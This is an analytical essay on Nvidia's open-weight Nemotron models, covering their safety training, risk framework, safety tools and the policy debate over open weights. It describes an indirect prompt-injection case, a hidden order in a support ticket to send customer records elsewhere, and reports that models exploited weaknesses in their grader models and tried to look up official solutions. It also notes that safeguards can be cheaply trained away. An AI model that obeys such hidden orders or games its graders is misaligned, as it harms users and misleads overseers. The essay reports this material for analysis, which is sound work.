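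Access to the weights also makes some kinds of safety research possible. The start-up Goodfire is working with Nvidia on monitors that check a model's activations, the numbers it computes while producing an answer, for signs of harmful intent. A customer who can only send text to a closed model can't see those numbers. Outsiders can also study much of Nemotron's training data and test whether a particular set of examples caused a fault.

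The argument about defenders is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. If a defender finds a software flaw first, the developer can issue a fix to everyone within days, whereas developing and distributing a vaccine for a new pathogen takes months at best. The letter discusses cyberattacks but never mentions biological or chemical weapons, which is a large omission in a general case for open weights.

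### How Nvidia trains its models to be safe

For Ultra, Nvidia used about 135,000 examples of how to handle sensitive requests. It started with 45,000 English examples prepared for Super and translated them into six other languages. It then translated them back into English and discarded those whose meaning had changed too much, about 10% to 15% in each language. The extra languages matter because a model may answer a request in German that it would refuse in English.

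Nvidia also trained a specialist "teacher" model to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. For example, a support ticket that a user asks an agent to summarise might contain a hidden order to send customer records elsewhere. Nemotron 3 Super wrote such attacks and revised them until Nemotron 3 Nano followed the hidden instructions, and Nvidia kept only the successful attacks for training. During training, a program checked whether the model had called the tool the attacker wanted it to use. Nvidia then used this teacher, along with the others, to train Ultra.

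As its models grew more capable, Nvidia noticed that they increasingly exploited weaknesses in the smaller models that graded their answers. Graders that reason before scoring helped but still failed in many cases, so Nvidia built a larger one from Ultra itself. To stop models from looking up the official solutions to software tasks, Nvidia also deleted later versions of the code and blocked downloads from GitHub.

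Scale AI used its FORTRESS test to measure how much more safety training could achieve. The test scores models on 500 dangerous prompts and on 500 harmless ones that look similar, and lower scores are better on both.

| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | Before extra training | After extra training |
|---|---|---|
| Risk score, with reasoning on | 25.8 | 15.3 |
| Risk score, with reasoning off | 56.4 | 38.1 |
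| Harmless requests refused, with reasoning on | 8.0% | 12.5% |

The retrained model with reasoning off still did worse than the original with reasoning on. A company that turned reasoning off to save money could therefore lose more safety than the retraining had added.

Scale AI also trained Nemotron 3.5 Bolt to decline requests to profile people, such as guessing which job applicants were born abroad. After training, the model declined 59% of these requests, up from 8%, and still completed nearly all the lawful versions of the same tasks. The training took 27 GPU-hours and cost about $186. Scale AI designed the tests and sells this kind of training, so it isn't a neutral judge, but the low cost is believable. Removing Llama's safeguards in 2023 cost a similar amount, so cheap training helps people who want to remove safeguards about as much as it helps careful companies.

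### Nvidia's risk framework

*Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025) sets out how Nvidia decides which models need closer review. Nvidia rates each model from MR1 to MR5 on its intended use, capabilities and autonomy, and the highest of the three ratings applies. The head of a business unit must approve a model rated MR4, and an independent committee, such as Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, must approve one rated MR5.

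Nvidia then scores individual hazards with a formula:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency is rated from 1 to 4 and each of the other terms from 0.5 to 2, with higher numbers for hazards that last longer, start faster or are harder to detect or predict. The total score ranges from 1 to 64. Suppose a model is very likely to produce disinformation (4). The disinformation appears intermittently (1) but instantly (2), is hard to detect (1) and occurs at random (2). The score is 4 × (1 + 2) × (1 + 2) = 36. If filters make the problem very unlikely (1), rate limits make it gradual (0.5) and hidden watermarks make it easy to detect (0.5), the score falls to 1 × (1 + 0.5) × (0.5 + 2), or about 4.

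Simkin and colleagues suggest the same three controls in their disinformation example. All three work when Nvidia runs the model on a server, but a person who downloads the weights can leave them out, and the score goes back to 36. According to the framework, Nvidia has fewer ways to reduce risk once a model is available for download.

The formula also has no term for how many people a hazard could harm. A very unlikely hazard that would kill thousands can score at most 16, the same as a frequent nuisance with middling scores for everything else. Nvidia partly makes up for this by requiring separate stress tests of frontier models for cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination.

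Nvidia defines a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced models in existence, and it wrote in August 2025 that it wasn't developing any. By that definition, a model that only equals the world's best isn't a frontier model. Nvidia uses "frontier" much more loosely in its marketing. Even if a general-purpose Nemotron doesn't meet the formal definition, it might be rated MR5 for having a wide variety of "undefined" capabilities.

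By 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic had more specific frameworks than Nvidia's. Both set thresholds for dangerous abilities, such as substantially helping someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, and tied them to safeguards required before release. Anthropic applied stricter protections to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 because it couldn't rule out that the model had reached such a threshold. Nvidia names similar dangers but doesn't set thresholds for them.

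Nvidia couldn't copy all of the labs' safeguards, because many of them depend on controlling access. OpenAI's preparation for releasing GPT-OSS in August 2025 is a better example to follow. Its researchers trained a version of the model to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, as an attacker might. OpenAI released the original model after finding that this version stayed below its threshold for high risk. Nvidia's framework calls for red-teaming, in which experts try to make a model misbehave, and automated scans with a tool called Garak. It doesn't list a test of what an attacker could achieve by retraining the model, which is the most important test for open weights.

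### What Model Risk Bench adds

In October 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft published a guide to the risks of using open-weight models in companies. *Managing open-weight model risk in enterprise deployments* (Scovetta, 2026) describes it as a shared set of risk categories, tests and controls. Nvidia built on this work for Model Risk Bench, which it announced on December 1.

IT之家's *助力AI管控* (2026) describes Model Risk Bench as a collection of risk definitions, tests and post-training methods. A company can test a model for weaknesses, train it to fix them, and test it again. Cisco contributed tools for checking code, detecting how agents use other software, protecting personal information and tracing where a model came from. The tracing tools could help with the problem of modified copies, at least for companies that want to know what they are running.

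These tools can help a bank avoid leaking its customers' data, but they don't stop a criminal who downloads the same model and never runs the tests. They also don't specify how dangerous a model must be before Nvidia would keep its weights private.

Nvidia also has a commercial reason to provide safety tools. It acknowledges in a post on its developer site that worries about safety and trust "impede the use of open models" for business agents. It offers the tools to address those worries, and companies can deploy the improved models through NIM, its licensed inference software. This is still safety work, but the commercial motive favours work on risks that companies pay to avoid over those that fall mostly on third parties.

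### The open letter and the safety coalition

Huang says he co-wrote the July letter, while Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, credits Microsoft with organising it. It appeared as the Trump administration was reportedly reviving a push to ban Chinese models. That week Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government would review whether Chinese companies were stealing American intellectual property and that it could impose sanctions, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang leads charge for open source AI* (2026). The letter doesn't mention China, but its signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models".

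They also ask it not to restrict distillation, in which developers train one model on another's outputs. Nvidia depends on this technique. For one of Ultra's teachers, it kept about 545,000 mathematical solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and it used other Chinese models for search, software repair and conversation. A ban on Chinese models could therefore affect both how Nvidia makes Nemotron and what its chip customers run.

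The letter had 25 signatories at first, including Meta, Microsoft, Palantir and Hugging Face. By August 2 it had 235, Willison reported. The longer list, in Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), includes OpenAI, Google, Amazon and SpaceX, as well as Nvidia's competitors AMD and Intel, but not Anthropic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wanted the United States to win "both in open source and proprietary models", The National (2026) reported.

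Also in July, Nvidia formed a coalition with other companies to develop and share tools for AI safety and cybersecurity, according to BNN Bloomberg. This coalition is separate from the Nemotron Coalition, which helps build the models. In September Nvidia released a software platform that monitors AI agents as they work and isolates them from one another and from the open internet. Dozens of companies took part, including Microsoft, IBM, SpaceX and Anthropic, but OpenAI, Google and Meta were not on Nvidia's list of partners.

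Anthropic's participation shows that a company can disagree with Nvidia about open weights and still work with it on safety. The platform is a good defence against accidents for companies that choose to install it. Like Model Risk Bench, the platform gives Nvidia no control over people who run Nvidia's models without it.

### Pacing, testing and export controls

Nvidia released the platform shortly after several AI leaders, including Altman, Anthropic's Dario Amodei and SpaceX's Elon Musk, had called for slower AI development. Huang did not join them. ABC News reported that he played down the most extreme scenarios and favoured safety measures that would let companies keep developing AI.

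Amodei made more specific proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026. He proposed mandatory risk assessments and outside testing for frontier labs, government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before labs use a much stronger model to help build the next one. He opposes a general pause. The table compares the main proposals.

| Proposal | Nvidia's position | What it would mean for open weights |
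|---|---|---|
| Ban on Chinese models | Against | American users would lose the strongest open models, though copies would remain |
| Required testing before release | Supports testing, but wants restrictions tied to "demonstrated harms" | Regulators would have one chance to act, before the weights are public |
| Slower development of frontier models | Prefers safety measures without a slowdown | Little direct effect on models that are well behind the frontier |
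| Chip export controls | Against | No direct effect on published files, but fewer chips to train and run them |

Nvidia and Amodei disagree most about when a government should act. Waiting for evidence of harm is reasonable for a closed model, because its maker can change it the next day. With open weights, thousands of people may already have the files by the time the evidence appears. A rule that applied the same test to both kinds of model would therefore be much weaker for open ones. But if officials act before there is evidence, they could block useful models over harms that never occur, and the delay would hurt small developers most.

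Nvidia and Anthropic disagree more openly about export controls. Huang called the American controls on AI chips "a failure" in May 2025, and his argument for keeping developers on Nvidia's hardware also supports selling it in China. Amodei had called for stronger controls that January. A Chinese lab that can't buy enough chips can still download Nemotron, its recipes and much of its data. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled exports of the most powerful models' weights, but the rule exempted open models. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later.

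Rules based on training computation would currently miss Nemotron as well. Ultra has 55 billion active parameters and Nvidia pretrained it on 20 trillion tokens, so pretraining took about 6.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. California's 2025 law on frontier AI applies to models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, about 15 times as many. The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, presumes that models above 10<sup>25</sup> pose "systemic risk" and denies them some of the exemptions it gives to other open-source models.

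Nemotron 4 could exceed the European computation threshold. If its largest version has a trillion parameters, uses a tenth of them for each token and trains on 25 trillion tokens, pretraining will take about 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations. Simkin and colleagues consider a model's uses, abilities and autonomy better indicators of risk than the computation used to train it. They have a point, since Ultra gained some of its ability from other companies' models, and its computation total doesn't include their training.

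### Does each side's policy suit its business?

Nvidia's positions all fit its interests. Open models help sell chips, export controls limit the countries where it can sell them, and slower AI development would probably reduce demand. If slower development cut its data-centre sales by 5%, Nvidia would lose more than $21 billion a year in sales at the rate of the October 2026 quarter. That is over three times the annual cloud payments used earlier as a rough cost for its models, so Nvidia may have more money at stake in the debate over how fast AI should develop than in the debate over open weights.

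The closed labs have similar incentives. A ban on strong open models would remove cheaper competitors such as Kimi K3, and export controls hold back the Chinese labs that make them. Required testing costs a large lab a small share of its revenue but might stop a start-up from releasing anything. Axios reported that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that Anthropic would use regulation to protect itself.

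Both Nvidia and labs that sell closed models signed the open-weights letter. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* noted that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, but OpenAI signed within days and Google soon followed. OpenAI and Google also publish open models, and signing a letter takes little effort, so their signatures are modest evidence of sincerity. Fortune's *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available* (2026) raised the same doubt about companies that defended Chinese models, including Replit, which makes coding tools and benefits when models get cheaper.

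Amodei's plan would also require his own company, Anthropic, to accept outside testing and perhaps delay its models, which would be expensive if competitors abroad didn't do the same. By contrast, it is hard to find a major safety policy Nvidia supports that would clearly reduce its sales. That is a reason to examine Nvidia's arguments more closely, but it doesn't make them wrong, since defenders would need good models whether or not Nvidia sold chips.

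Companies could show that they take the risks seriously more convincingly by acting against their commercial interests than by making statements. Nvidia could withhold a finished Nemotron model that failed a safety test. A closed lab could support rules that exempt weaker open models, even when those models take some of its customers.

### Are the models dangerous yet?

Ultra is a poor tool for the most serious cyberattacks. It fails almost all of the hardest command-line tasks, and breaking into a well-defended network requires completing many such tasks in a row. An attacker who wanted an open model could download a much more capable one from DeepSeek or Zhipu. Withholding Ultra would therefore have prevented very little harm.

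The risk of biological weapons is harder to judge from public scores. Ultra answers most advanced science questions correctly but does badly on research problems. Making a weapon also takes laboratory skills, which neither kind of test measures. FORTRESS measures whether a model will help with a dangerous request, but not whether its help would work.

General scores can also understate what a model could do after more training, as Lila Sciences' work on quantum dots suggests. Someone with the right data might turn a mediocre general model into a good specialist for a harmful task. Such data is much harder to get for weapons than for ordinary chemistry, which offers some protection.

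Nvidia's specialised biology models need separate assessment for the same reason. CodonFM 5B, which Nvidia announced alongside Nemotron 4 Super, is meant to help design new treatments and might do poorly on any general test. Nvidia's framework puts "molecule discovery" in MR3. At that level, engineers document their tests and safeguards but don't need an executive's approval unless the model's intended use or autonomy raises its rating.

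The risk would change most if Nvidia released a model better than every other open one. Until then, a malicious user gains little from Nemotron that isn't already available elsewhere. If Nemotron 4 were that model, it would give everyone abilities that only closed labs had controlled, and Nvidia could no longer argue that keeping it private would make little difference.
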